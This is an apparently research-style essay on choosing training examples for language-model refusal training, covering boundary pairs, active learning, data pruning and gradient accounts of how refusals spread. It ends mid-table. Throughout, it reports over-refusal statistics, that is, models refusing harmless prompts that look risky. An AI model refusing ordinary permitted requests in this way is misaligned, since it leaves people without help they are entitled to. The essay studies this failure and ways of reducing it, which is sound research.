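The two examples in each pair differ by 0.02 in length. In the close pair, that is as large as the difference in harm, so the line tilts by 45 degrees. The closer a boundary pair is, the more care its writer has to take to keep everything irrelevant the same. Adding clear examples also helps. For instance, a short, plainly harmless request at 0.6 would reveal the tilt, because the tilted line puts it on the harmful side. This is a reason to mix clear and borderline examples that doesn't show up in the one-dimensional problem.

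Many policies also depend on several conditions at once. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach a robot a rule of this type. A "house" was a pink triangle on top of a square, so three of the shapes' six features mattered. After one example of a house, 64 rules are still possible, since any combination of the six features might matter. A second house that changes all three irrelevant features reduces the 64 to 8. Three non-houses that each change a different relevant feature then reduce the 8 to 4, 2 and 1. The most efficient lesson therefore has five examples: two houses that are as different as possible, and three near misses.

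Without guidance, 22 of the 24 people began with a house, but only six taught the rule exactly, and only about a third of their non-houses were as informative as possible. In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz explained the strategy to ten people, who then taught a different rule, that an "ice cream" was a circle on top of a yellow triangle. Only one taught it in five examples. The others usually made negative examples that differed from an ice cream in a single relevant feature, as instructed, but kept changing the same feature.

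A developer who writes a hundred boundary pairs that change only the date in an election reminder makes the same mistake. The right answer also depends on whether the election is real and whether actual voters will read the message, and a model can learn those conditions only from pairs that vary them. As a general rule, Cakmak and Thomaz suggest training classifiers on a few representatives that span the category, plus borderline examples that show its limits.

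Relying on close examples also makes wrong labels more damaging. If each of the seven labels in the halving procedure has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9 to the power of 7, or 48%. One early mistake discards the half of the line that contains the boundary, and later answers can't recover it. With 200 random labels, most wrong labels have correct ones nearby that conflict with them. Taking the majority answer of three people lowers the error rate to 2.8% per question, if they err independently, and raises the chance of seven right answers to 82%. This takes 21 labels, still about a tenth of the random total. The calculation doesn't cover contested cases, where the judges disagree about the policy itself.

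### Asking about uncertain cases

Active learning extends the halving idea to data with many features. In its best-known form, *uncertainty sampling*, a model scores a pool of unlabelled requests, people label the ones it is least sure about, the model trains on those labels, and the cycle repeats. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes the most uncertain example as one to which the model gives every class the same probability. For a classifier that decides whether to refuse, that is a 50% probability of refusal. Some versions measure uncertainty by the gap between the two most likely classes, or by the entropy of all the probabilities, but with only two classes every version ranks requests in the same order.

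These scores measure closeness to the model's own boundary, which may be far from the policy's, so uncertainty sampling can miss errors the model makes with confidence. A model that reacts to the word "attack" might give the question about the mayor's record a 50% probability of refusal. Uncertainty sampling would select that question, and the label would be useful. But the same model might give the friendly reminder with the wrong date a 1% probability of refusal, so it would not be selected for labeling.

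MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* recommend labelling in batches, because retraining a large model after every label is impractical. But a batch of the most uncertain requests may contain near copies, so several methods also select for variety. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents a Google method that selects a subset for both usefulness and diversity. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises another Google method, in which a language model first labels a large pool. The method then clusters the results, finds where positive and negative labels overlap, and sends only those cases to experts.

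### Typical examples first, unusual ones later

Uncertainty sampling often does no better than random selection when a model has few labels, a problem that researchers call the *cold start*. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argued that the best examples at this stage are the opposite of those it selects. Their theoretical model divides the data into an easy region, where each label reduces errors quickly, and a hard region, where it reduces them slowly:

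error = p × E(m₁) + (1 − p) × E(α × m₂)

The easy region contains a share p of all cases and has m₁ labels, and the hard region has m₂. E is a function that falls as labels accumulate, and α states how much less a label achieves in the hard region. Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, illustrate the model with p = 0.5, α = 0.05 and E(x) = exp(−0.1x). With those values, the next label has the following effect:

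| Labels so far, half in each region | Error removed by one more easy label | Error removed by one more hard label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.75 points | 0.24 points |
| 100 | 0.03 points | 0.19 points |

After about 63 labels, another label helps more in the hard region than in the easy one, because the learner already makes few errors in the easy region. If clear requests are the easy region and borderline ones the hard region, a developer should start with clear requests and then move to borderline ones.

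To test this on images, Hacohen and colleagues needed a measure that works before a model has any labels. They defined the *typicality* of an image by how closely its neighbours surround it:

typicality(x) = 1 ÷ average distance from x to its 20 nearest neighbours

TypiClust measures the distances between features that a network has learned without labels. It sorts the images into clusters and picks the most typical image from each of the largest clusters that have no labeled images yet. Without the clustering step, it chose nearly identical images, and accuracy was lower.

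Typicality isn't the same as distance from the boundary. A request could have many close neighbours and still be borderline if a lot of people ask similar things. Another of their experiments tested borderline examples more directly. They trained a network on every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used it to find the images it could only narrowly assign to a class. New networks trained on small sets of these images did even worse than those trained by ordinary uncertainty sampling. Images close to the boundary made poor first examples even when uncertainty was measured well, so unreliable measurements can't fully explain the cold start.

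Hacohen and Weinshall compared selection methods at several label budgets. The figures are test accuracy in per cent, and ImageNet-50 is a set of larger photographs in 50 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 labels | CIFAR-10, 8,000 | CIFAR-10, 30,000 | ImageNet-50, 200 labels | ImageNet-50, 8,000 | ImageNet-50, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.8 | 76.0 | 87.2 | 9.3 | 61.8 | 79.8 |
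| Typical (TypiClust) | 34.1 | 75.7 | 87.1 | 11.3 | 61.8 | 80.1 |
| Least confident | 29.7 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 8.9 | 61.5 | 79.6 |
| Uncertain and varied (BADGE) | 31.3 | 76.5 | 88.1 | 9.4 | 61.3 | 80.8 |

As predicted, the better choice shifts from typical to uncertain images as the number of labels grows, but the differences are small. With 200 labels, typical images gave a gain of about two points over random ones, and with 8,000 the choice hardly mattered. With 30,000, choosing images that were both uncertain and varied gave a gain of about one point. Choosing the images with the least confident predictions, without regard to variety, helped on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet-50.

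The number of labels at which the order reverses varies by problem, so a developer needs a way to detect it. Hacohen and Weinshall's method, SelectAL, removes about 5% of the labelled data (the most typical examples, the least typical or a random sample) and retrains the model. If accuracy falls furthest without the typical examples, the next labels should go to typical cases. In their experiments, SelectAL always chose typical examples first, then random ones, then uncertain ones. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) criticizes this approach for requiring many training runs and using up labelled data for validation when labels are scarce. It proposes a single method that adapts as the budget grows.

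A developer with an existing refusal set could run the same test by removing 5% of the clearest requests, then 5% of those closest to the refusal boundary, and fine-tuning again each time. The developer would need to measure over-refusals and missed refusals separately.

### Choosing which labelled examples to keep

The same question comes up when a developer has plenty of labeled examples and wants to train on only some of them. *Dataset cartography*, which Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, records the probability that a model gives to the correct label after each pass through the training data. An example is easy if the probability is high throughout, ambiguous if it varies a lot (such as 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 on successive passes), and hard to learn if it stays low.

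On several language tasks, training on the most ambiguous third of the data worked about as well as training on all of it, and often did better on unfamiliar test sets. Small training sets also needed some easy examples, or the model failed to learn. Many of the hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels.

In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues studied *data pruning*, which discards part of a training set in the hope that a model will learn as much from the rest. Their analysis favoured keeping easy examples when data is scarce relative to the number of features, and hard examples when it is abundant. This result agrees with the budget reversal, although it came from a different mathematical model.

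### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) gives stronger support for the pruning result. It analyzes a linear classifier with N features and P training examples, assuming correct labels and an accurate measure of each example's distance from the boundary. When P is much larger than N, the best strategy keeps only about 2N examples, all in a thin band near the boundary but not touching it. The next table applies Dohmatob's formulas to 40 features and 4,000 examples.

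| Examples kept | Number | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 2.4% |
| Random | 80 | 21% |
| Furthest from the boundary | 80 | 10% |
| Thin band one standard deviation from the boundary | 80 | 0.38% |
| Closest to the boundary | 80 | 0.27% |
| Thin band very near the boundary | 80 | 0.23% |

Most of this gain must come from keeping examples at the same distance from the boundary rather than from choosing borderline ones, because the band one standard deviation away, which consists of fairly clear cases, does almost as well. The model in this analysis learns by minimising squared error, which pushes it to give every example in a class the same score, and it can do that only if all of them are equally far from the boundary. Language models usually train with a different measure of error, cross-entropy, and Dohmatob links the slow progress of training on all the data to measures like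 squared error. The tenfold improvement may therefore not carry over to safety fine-tuning.

Dohmatob finds that keeping the clearest 54% of examples works best when there are far fewer examples than features. At one example per hundred features, however, this lowers the error only from 47.5% to 47.1%. If the measure of distance is poor, keeping every example works best in this regime.

Label quality matters as well as quantity. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, simulated large and small datasets, each with good and bad labels. Keeping only the hard examples beat using all of them only when the dataset was large and the labels were good. They also proved that, in a large dataset with systematically wrong labels, an accurate selector should keep easy examples. Wrong labels do the most damage near the boundary, as in the halving procedure.

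They looked for the same pattern in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. Easy images worked better for training when the experiment started from 160,000 examples, and hard images worked better when it started from all 1.2 million. However, the labels came from a model trained on the starting set, so the larger set also produced better labels. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the reversal was due to quantity alone.

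Dohmatob and colleagues take their evidence on language models from mathematics. A model trained on 1,000 selected problems solved 56.7% of the questions in AIME, an American competition, compared with 53.3% for a model trained on the full set of 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, though, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 training examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues attribute the contrast to the original model, which was already strong on the average question but weak on the hardest ones. This explanation fits their theory, but they applied it to results that others had already published. A hard mathematics problem also takes a lot of reasoning to solve, whereas a borderline request may be short and easy to judge.

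The most direct challenge to using hard examples comes from *preference training*, in which a language model learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked such pairs by difficulty. They trained models on half the data, measured the loss on the other half, and counted pairs with a high loss as difficult. Across two datasets and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, leaving out the most difficult pairs improved the models' responses. Presenting the pairs in order from easy to difficult added little. The best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

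Gao and colleagues suspected wrong labels and tested for them by reversing the preferences in the most difficult 40% of pairs. Performance still fell. So most of those labels can't have been wrong, but a sizeable minority could have been. If 30% had been wrong, reversing every label would have made 70% wrong.

Their result is compatible with the theory of pruning, because "hard" means something different in each. Dohmatob's hard examples lie close to the boundary. A high loss means that the model favours the wrong response, often by a wide margin, so the pairs that Gao and colleagues removed resemble the hard-to-learn examples in dataset cartography more than the ambiguous ones. A developer who filters refusal data by loss could discard the false election reminder, an example that a model confidently gets wrong and most needs to learn from. Gao and colleagues measured the general quality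 of responses, so their experiment doesn't show how the same filter would affect either kind of refusal error.

### Edited examples and keywords

Selection methods can only choose among existing requests, but a developer can also write the missing ones. Two studies from 2020 developed this idea for language. Matt Gardner and colleagues built *contrast sets* for ten existing test collections by making small edits to test items that usually changed the right answer. Models that did well on the original items often did much worse on the edited ones, which suggests that they had relied on cues that happened to accompany the right answer.

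Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton asked people to revise film reviews just enough to turn a positive review into a negative one, or the reverse. They called the result *counterfactually augmented data*. Classifiers trained on the original reviews had picked up irrelevant signals, such as mentions of the film's genre. Classifiers trained on both the originals and the revisions were less sensitive to those signals.

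A small calculation shows why this should work for refusals. Suppose a training set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the word "forge" appears in 40 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. A model that sees the word can be 95% confident that the request is harmful. Now suppose the developer gives every request a twin with the opposite label and keeps "forge" wherever it appears, for example by turning a question about how to forge a signature into one about how to detect a forged signature. The word now appears in 42 harmful and 42 harmless requests, so it no longer predicts the label on its own. Adding more clear examples from the original source instead would leave the model's confidence at 95%.

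However, the edits can create new shortcuts. If every harmless twin contains the words "for a novel", a model can learn that these words make any request acceptable. William Huang and colleagues (2020) tested edited data on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that models trained on it generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of unedited data. Nitish Joshi and He He (2022) traced such results partly to a lack of variety in the edits. As with the robot's houses, the edits have to change different conditions from one pair to the next.

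### Few labels or many?

Most of these results depend on whether the learner is in the few-label or the many-label regime. A pretrained language model with no safety fine-tuning is hard to place. It has seen no refusal labels, so by label count it is in the few-label regime, but the clusters that Pan and colleagues found suggest it may have little left to learn about telling clear cases apart. In Dohmatob's terms, pretraining reduces the number of features the model still has to learn from refusal examples, which moves it towards the many-label regime even if those examples are few.

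Starting with good features doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of typical examples. Hacohen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on features that a network had already learned from unlabelled images, and typical examples still worked best when labels were few. But that network had learned only from images, whereas a language model has also been trained on text about what people consider criminal or dangerous.

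The same model can probably be in different regimes on different topics, as in the mathematics results. It may need little help to recognise that forging ballots is fraud, so further labels there would be more useful on borderline examples. But it can't know which satire about candidates a particular company allows. For a rule like that, the first examples should be clear and varied, with close pairs added once the model handles the clear cases. Before training, a developer can check which regime applies to each topic by showing the model the policy and some clear requests, then counting how many it classifies correctly.

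Recognising a harmful request and declining it are separate abilities, and the model has to learn both. A pretrained model may identify a request for forged ballots as criminal and still continue the text with instructions. It needs some examples of refusals of clearly harmful requests to learn to decline, even on topics where those examples teach it nothing about which requests are harmful.

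## Why training on clear refusals spreads to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse clearly harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse harmless ones. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every request, so each example also affects how the model responds to other requests.

### From one training example to another request

Training scores the model on each example with a number called the *loss*, which falls as the desired response becomes more probable. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every weight, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the loss. A training step moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction:

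change in weights = −η × g(training request, refusal)

Here g is the gradient and η (eta), the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The model then uses the changed weights on every other request. For a small step, the effect on one of them is approximately

change in log P(refusal | new request) ≈ η × g(new request, refusal) · g(training request, refusal)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The sum is large when both refusals depend on the same weights in the same way, and close to zero when they depend on different weights.

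A model with two adjustable weights shows the effect. One weight responds to alarming words and the other to a harmful purpose, and every request starts with a 12% chance of refusal. The model then takes one training step, with η set to 1, on refusing the request for forged ballots.

| Request | Alarming word | Harmful purpose | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Help me forge 500 absentee ballots." | 1 | 1 | 12% | 44% |
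| Friendly reminder with the wrong date | 0 | 1 | 12% | 25% |
| "How should our campaign attack the mayor's record?" | 1 | 0 | 12% | 25% |
| "When do the polls open on Tuesday?" | 0 | 0 | 12% | 12% |

Refusal should spread to the false reminder but not to the question about the mayor. A single clear example can't teach the model this difference, because it shares a feature with each.

A second step, which trains the model to answer the question about the mayor, lowers that question's refusal rate from 25% to 20%. It also lowers the rate for the forged ballots from 44% to 38%, because the two requests share a weight. If the steps keep alternating, refusal of the mayor question peaks at about 34% and then falls as the model learns to rely on purpose instead of wording. Correct labels for both requests are enough to produce this fall in this model, because it has a weight for purpose and training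 continues for as long as necessary.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, apply a more detailed version of the rule to language models:

Δ log P(x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

The model trains on request x with response y, and x′ is another request. G is the training example's push on the model's output scores, with one score for each possible next token. K measures how much of that push carries over from x to x′, and consists of dot products between the gradients of the two requests' scores. A converts the changed scores for x′ into changed log-probabilities. Lu and colleagues apply the formula to the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses. In their summary, the change in the probability of refusing x′ is roughly proportional to K.

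### Similarity during refusal training

Lu and colleagues tested how far refusals spread by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. They followed an earlier recipe called Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B did so for about 75%. All three also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked risky. Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together during training.

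Lu and colleagues also tracked three prompts by adding up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". In the smallest model, even "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" had about a 10% chance of refusal during the early and middle stages of training. That chance changed little in the two larger models. The chance of refusal can therefore rise long before the model refuses a prompt, and a test that only counts refusals would miss this.

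They then estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 risky-looking harmless ones and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful prompts and the risky-looking harmless ones started high and stayed high throughout fine-tuning, even as the model learned to refuse.

Other work on fine-tuning makes this stability plausible. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) used 14 language tasks to test a theory that treats K as fixed. The theory often fitted when they phrased a task as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that K changes during fine-tuning but its directions stay stable, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also finds gradient similarity relatively stable. However, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that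 earlier studies assumed, without measuring it, that fine-tuning stays close to the kind of approximation that treats K as fixed.

So far, the evidence for the gradient account is correlational, in that two kinds of prompt have similar gradients and the model comes to refuse both. The similarity score is also crude. It is higher between risky-looking and ordinary prompts than between pairs of ordinary prompts, so it must reflect something besides apparent harm. Lu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in pretraining. A stronger test is to reduce the similarity and see whether refusals still spread.

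### Separating the prompts before refusal training

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose *contrastive refinement* (DCR), which adds a stage of less than a minute before ordinary refusal training. The model processes 500 harmful prompts and 250 risky-looking harmless ones, and training adjusts its internal state at a middle layer so that prompts from the same group move closer together and the two groups move apart. The loss pushes hardest on pairs from different groups that are still very similar and has no effect on those already far enough apart. The later layers stay frozen.

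All 250 harmless prompts come from XSTest, which is also one of the five over-refusal test sets, an overlap Lu and colleagues acknowledge. In their most relevant comparison, they add XSTest's harmless prompts, with answers, directly to the fine-tuning data. The next table excludes XSTest and shows average over-refusal across the other four sets (CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest).

| Model | Ordinary refusal training | With harmless prompts added | With separation first |
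|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 22.5% | 22.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.3% | 18.3% | 8.5% |

With XSTest excluded, separation still has an advantage of about ten points over adding the prompts directly for each model. On XSTest itself, the advantage was 23 and 19 points for the two Qwen models and 9 for Llama 3, so including it would have exaggerated the benefit for the Qwen models. Separation did not noticeably increase missed refusals. Compared with adding the prompts directly, safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 77% to 81% in the smallest model and changed by at most one point in the others. General ability declined somewhat. For instance, Llama 3's score on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%.

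Adding the harmless prompts directly to the training data had surprisingly little effect. Even after training on answers to XSTest's harmless prompts, the three models still refused 16% to 26% of them, possibly because these prompts made up only about 1% of the training data. Separation may have worked better partly because it gave the same prompts their own training stage, so the comparison doesn't show that contrastive training is better than a larger share of ordinary examples.

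The result also doesn't prove the explanation. Similarity between the two groups dropped after the separation stage, but Lu and colleagues measured it on XSTest prompts, and the model had just learned to separate the harmless half of those prompts. Their mathematical argument that moving internal states apart must lower K drops a term that grows as the states move apart, so the stated bound doesn't follow.

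### Why correct labels may not be enough

K measures how strongly two prompts are linked, whether training pushes the model toward refusing or answering. If refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones, answers to harmless prompts should spread in the same way and counteract them. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why the two effects might not cancel out.

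They found that harmful examples push the weights in a few shared directions, while harmless examples push them in more scattered directions. Pushes in similar directions add up to a much larger total. One hundred pushes of length 1 at right angles to one another have a combined length of 10. If each pair instead has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the combined length is about 71.

Part of the agreement comes from refusals tending to repeat the same phrases. To measure this, Chen and colleagues paired 200 harmless prompts with the refusals they had used for 200 harmful ones, then calculated how much of the squared gradient lay in its ten strongest directions.

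| Prompts and responses | Share in ten directions | Share after removing the average push |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refused | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless prompts, refused | 57% | 32% |
| Harmless prompts, answered | 29% | 24% |

Refusing harmless prompts instead of answering them raised the concentration from 29% to 57%, and switching to harmful prompts with the same refusals raised it to 78%, so both the repeated text and the prompts contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement in safety responses from the reasons given for it, and finds that the statement itself contributes significantly to over-refusal. Formulaic openings made models more sensitive to superficial cues even when the openings contained no explicit refusal. A developer could therefore reduce over-refusal by rewording refusals, whichever requests they train on.

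*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes the prompts' contribution to their wording. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and training can turn both the harmful and the harmless wording into cues for refusal. In the two-weight model, the weight for alarming words represents these cues. The study reports that fine-tuning that accounts for them better balances resisting misuse with answering harmless requests.

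Chen and colleagues then asked which response to a risky-looking harmless prompt the shared directions favour. They define a *refusal margin* for each prompt:

margin = log P(refusal) − log P(answer)

A step on harmful examples changes it by approximately

change in margin ≈ η × (g(prompt, refusal) − g(prompt, answer)) · g(harmful examples)

The margin rises if the harmful examples' gradient matches refusing the prompt better than answering it. Chen and colleagues checked a stricter condition, that the ten shared directions alone push towards refusal strongly enough to outweigh any opposing effect of the remaining directions. Across three models and five stages of training, the condition held for 70% to 84% of the risky-looking harmless prompts held out of training.

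After a training step on the harmful examples, the observed changes in the margin correlated only moderately with the predicted ones (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37). The formula captures a real tendency but would not reliably predict which particular prompts a model will start to refuse.

### Removing the shared directions

Chen and colleagues use this analysis in a training method called GOAL. Before training, it calculates a gradient for each of 200 harmful examples and finds the ten strongest directions among them. During training, it changes only the gradients of the risky-looking harmless examples:

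adjusted gradient = gradient − its part in the ten shared directions

This is called *gradient orthogonalisation* because the adjusted gradient is at right angles to all ten directions. Harmful and ordinary examples keep their full gradients. GOAL also adds a contrastive loss, similar to the one in DCR, that separates harmful prompts from risky-looking ones at the model's last layer.

Weakening the examples that teach the correct response can favour that response over a refusal. A training step towards answering a prompt can also make refusing it more likely, perhaps because both responses share the same polite style. In the directions the two responses share, the step often raises the likelihood of the refusal more than that of the answer, so removing that part of the step favours the answer. Chen and colleagues found that this held for 70% to 76% of the prompts they tested.

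The training set had 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers and 100 risky-looking harmless prompts with answers. Plain fine-tuning used the same 500 examples as GOAL, so any difference in their results comes from the method. The table gives average over-refusal rates across five test sets. Three of these sets draw on the same sources as the training prompts but contain none of the same prompts.

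| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Orthogonalisation only | Full GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 17.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.1% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.0% | 16.0% | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.3% | 6.2% | not tested | 4.7% |

For both Llama models, most of the drop in over-refusal came from the correctly labelled examples. Plain fine-tuning cut over-refusal by about 24 points, and GOAL cut it by another five or six. Gemma benefited more from GOAL than from the examples alone. On the safety tests, GOAL scored at least as well as plain fine-tuning, except on one test of Qwen 3, where it scored less than 0.1 points lower.

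The extra answers also seem to be useful. Three people judged Llama 2 7B's responses to 200 harmless prompts that looked risky, without knowing which method had produced each response. They counted 21.5% as unwarranted refusals after plain fine-tuning and 10% after GOAL. The share that both answered the prompt and scored well for helpfulness and correctness rose from 66.5% to 76%.

Risky-looking harmless prompts made up a fifth of Chen and colleagues' training data, compared with about 1% in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, where adding them barely helped. The different proportions may explain the different results, but so may the starting models. Lu and colleagues started with models that had no refusal training, while Chen and colleagues started with chat models that already refused too much.

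The same difference makes it harder to compare the two remedies directly. When Chen and colleagues ran DCR on their four models, it beat plain fine-tuning in only 7 of 20 comparisons on over-refusal. But Lu and colleagues designed DCR to separate prompts before a model learns to refuse, and these models had already learned to refuse. The result suggests that DCR is less useful for correcting an existing assistant, but it doesn't refute the original experiment.

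The clearest evidence that harmful examples cause over-refusal comes from training Llama 2 7B with less weight on them.

| Weight on harmful examples | Average over-refusal | Unsafe responses, four combined safety sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.2% |

Over-refusal falls as the weight falls, as the gradient account predicts. But halving the weight reduced over-refusal by only two points and made unsafe responses almost six times as common. Most of the remaining over-refusal must have other causes, such as the refusal training the model had before this experiment. Orthogonalisation alone reduced over-refusal to about the same rate as halving the weight did, with only 1.9% unsafe responses.

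A second test checked whether the choice of directions matters. Removing the ten strongest directions of ordinary examples raised over-refusal from 14.5% to 26.9%, which suggests that the harmful examples' directions are special. But removing ten random directions raised it to 18.9%, which is hard to explain. The gradient has over a million dimensions, so ten random directions should contain almost none of it, and removing them should have given the same result as plain fine-tuning. Until someone explains the discrepancy, this test is weaker evidence than the experiment with reduced weights. Chen and colleagues also say that their analysis does not identify the harmful gradients as the sole cause of over-refusal.

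### The boundary inside the model

Both remedies assume that a model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that look risky. Chen and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama 2 7B. At layer 13 of 32, a classifier scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen risky-looking one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By layer 29, the figure fell to 68%. The model seems to form the distinction partway through its processing and then partly lose it. When Lu and colleagues sorted XSTest's prompts into two clusters without using the labels, accuracy stayed below 76% at every layer of their models.

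To select prompts for MORBench, Pan and colleagues calculated the average internal state for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that several models refused, then found the direction from the first average to the second. From a large pool of rewritten prompts, they picked those whose direction from the harmful examples was closest to this one. In English, Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the general pool and 61% of the selected prompts.

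Other models refused much less often. DeepSeek-R1 70B refused 1.3% of the pool and 2.4% of the selected prompts. Llama 2 7B itself refused only 1% of the selected prompts in Italian and 8% in French. A harmless prompt that resembles harmful ones therefore isn't always refused. The selection also used harmless prompts that the Llama 2 and DeepSeek models had already refused, so a high refusal rate on similar prompts shows where refusals cluster but doesn't establish what causes them.

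Anonto and colleagues compared refused prompts with similar accepted ones. They found that Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of paraphrases that looked risky and differed from the original mainly in wording, but 4.2% of low-risk paraphrases that stayed close to the original wording. They classed 59% of the refusals in the low-risk group as seriously inconsistent, compared with 28% in the risky-looking group. Refusals may follow a more regular pattern when the wording looks risky than when it is milder.

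However, the measure rises with the differences between a refused prompt and its accepted neighbours in word meaning, predicted probabilities and how poorly the model predicts the text. It would therefore give a low score to a prompt that the model refuses while accepting an almost identical one, even though this is the clearest kind of contradiction. Counting how often the decision changes within each set of paraphrases would be a more direct test.

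Pan and colleagues also tested whether prompts near the model's boundary make better training examples. They used preference training, treating GPT-4o's response as better than the model's own. One version of the training used 2,400 prompts selected by their method, and the other used prompts drawn at random from the general pool.

| Model and test set | Refused before | After random prompts | After boundary prompts |
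|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MORBench | 32.6% | 32.3% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2, OR-Bench hard subset | 76.5% | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, MORBench | 25.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, OR-Bench hard subset | 52.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% |

The boundary prompts reduced refusals about twice as much as the random ones, but the largest reduction was only 2.8 points. Choosing harmless examples close to the boundary helped in every comparison, yet Llama 2 still refused almost three quarters of the hard subset. The table covers only harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether the same training made the models answer harmful prompts more often.

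## Fine-tuning experiments that vary the examples

A few hundred refusals can make a language model much safer. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions. The resulting model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. They then repeated the training, adding 100 to 2,000 harmful requests, most of them paired with refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make the responses much less harmful, and the model did no worse on tests of general ability.

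With 2,000 examples added, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. The harmful requests were a random sample from a collection people had written to provoke bad responses, so many were clear cases, such as a request for a guide to breaking into a house. Others were less clear, such as a request to list the worst insults, which the model also learned to refuse. The added examples included few harmless requests with alarming words, and Bianchi and colleagues suspected that this was one reason for the overcaution.

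The form of the request also mattered. Models that had learned to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, still complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. A model can therefore learn about phrasing when the developer meant to teach it about harm.

### Refusing part of a topic

Most later experiments train on harmless examples as well as refusals. *Safety for Whom?* does this for political persuasion, where the model should refuse to write propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same events. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model that refused only 9.47% of their harmful political prompts before this training.

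To obtain refusals, the researchers put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt and kept the response if a guard classifier labelled it a refusal. The first attempt failed for 8,009 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Further attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79. A developer who drops the failures instead of retrying may be discarding the least clear cases, and so may end up with a more prototypical training set without intending to.

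A generator made boundary pairs by turning each harmful prompt into a harmless request for facts and a harmful request for persuasion, manipulation or incitement. The target was a clearly harmful request in 40% of pairs, a borderline one in 40% and a mixture in the remaining 20%.

The two kinds of example also had different losses. For harmful prompts, the researchers used the ordinary loss:

loss = −log P(refusal | request)

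For harmless prompts, they penalised any departure from the original model's predictions for the next token:

loss = sum over tokens of P₀(token) × log[P₀(token) ÷ P(token)]

P₀ is the original model's probability and P is the current model's. Suppose the original model begins with a refusal 2% of the time and the partly trained model does so 50% of the time. The second loss is about 0.6, and it falls to zero as the model returns to 2%. The harmless examples therefore train the model to keep its old behaviour instead of teaching it new answers. That suits Qwen3-8B, which refused only 2% of XSTest's harmless prompts before training. In an assistant that already refuses too much, this loss would preserve the over-refusal.

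Training only on refusals of political prompts raised the refusal rate for harmful political prompts to 84.75%. It also cut unsafe responses on three general collections of harmful prompts from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model now refused 185 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (74%), up from 5 before training. Few of those prompts concern politics, so the refusals had spread far beyond the training topic, as the gradient account would predict.

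### Adding the harmless halves

The researchers then added 4,986 harmless halves to the training data, apparently on top of 5,000 general harmless prompts already there. They tested both models on 1,539 held-out pairs. The refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the harmless halves and from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful halves.

| Errors on 1,539 pairs | Without harmless halves in training | With them | Change |
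|---|---|---|---|
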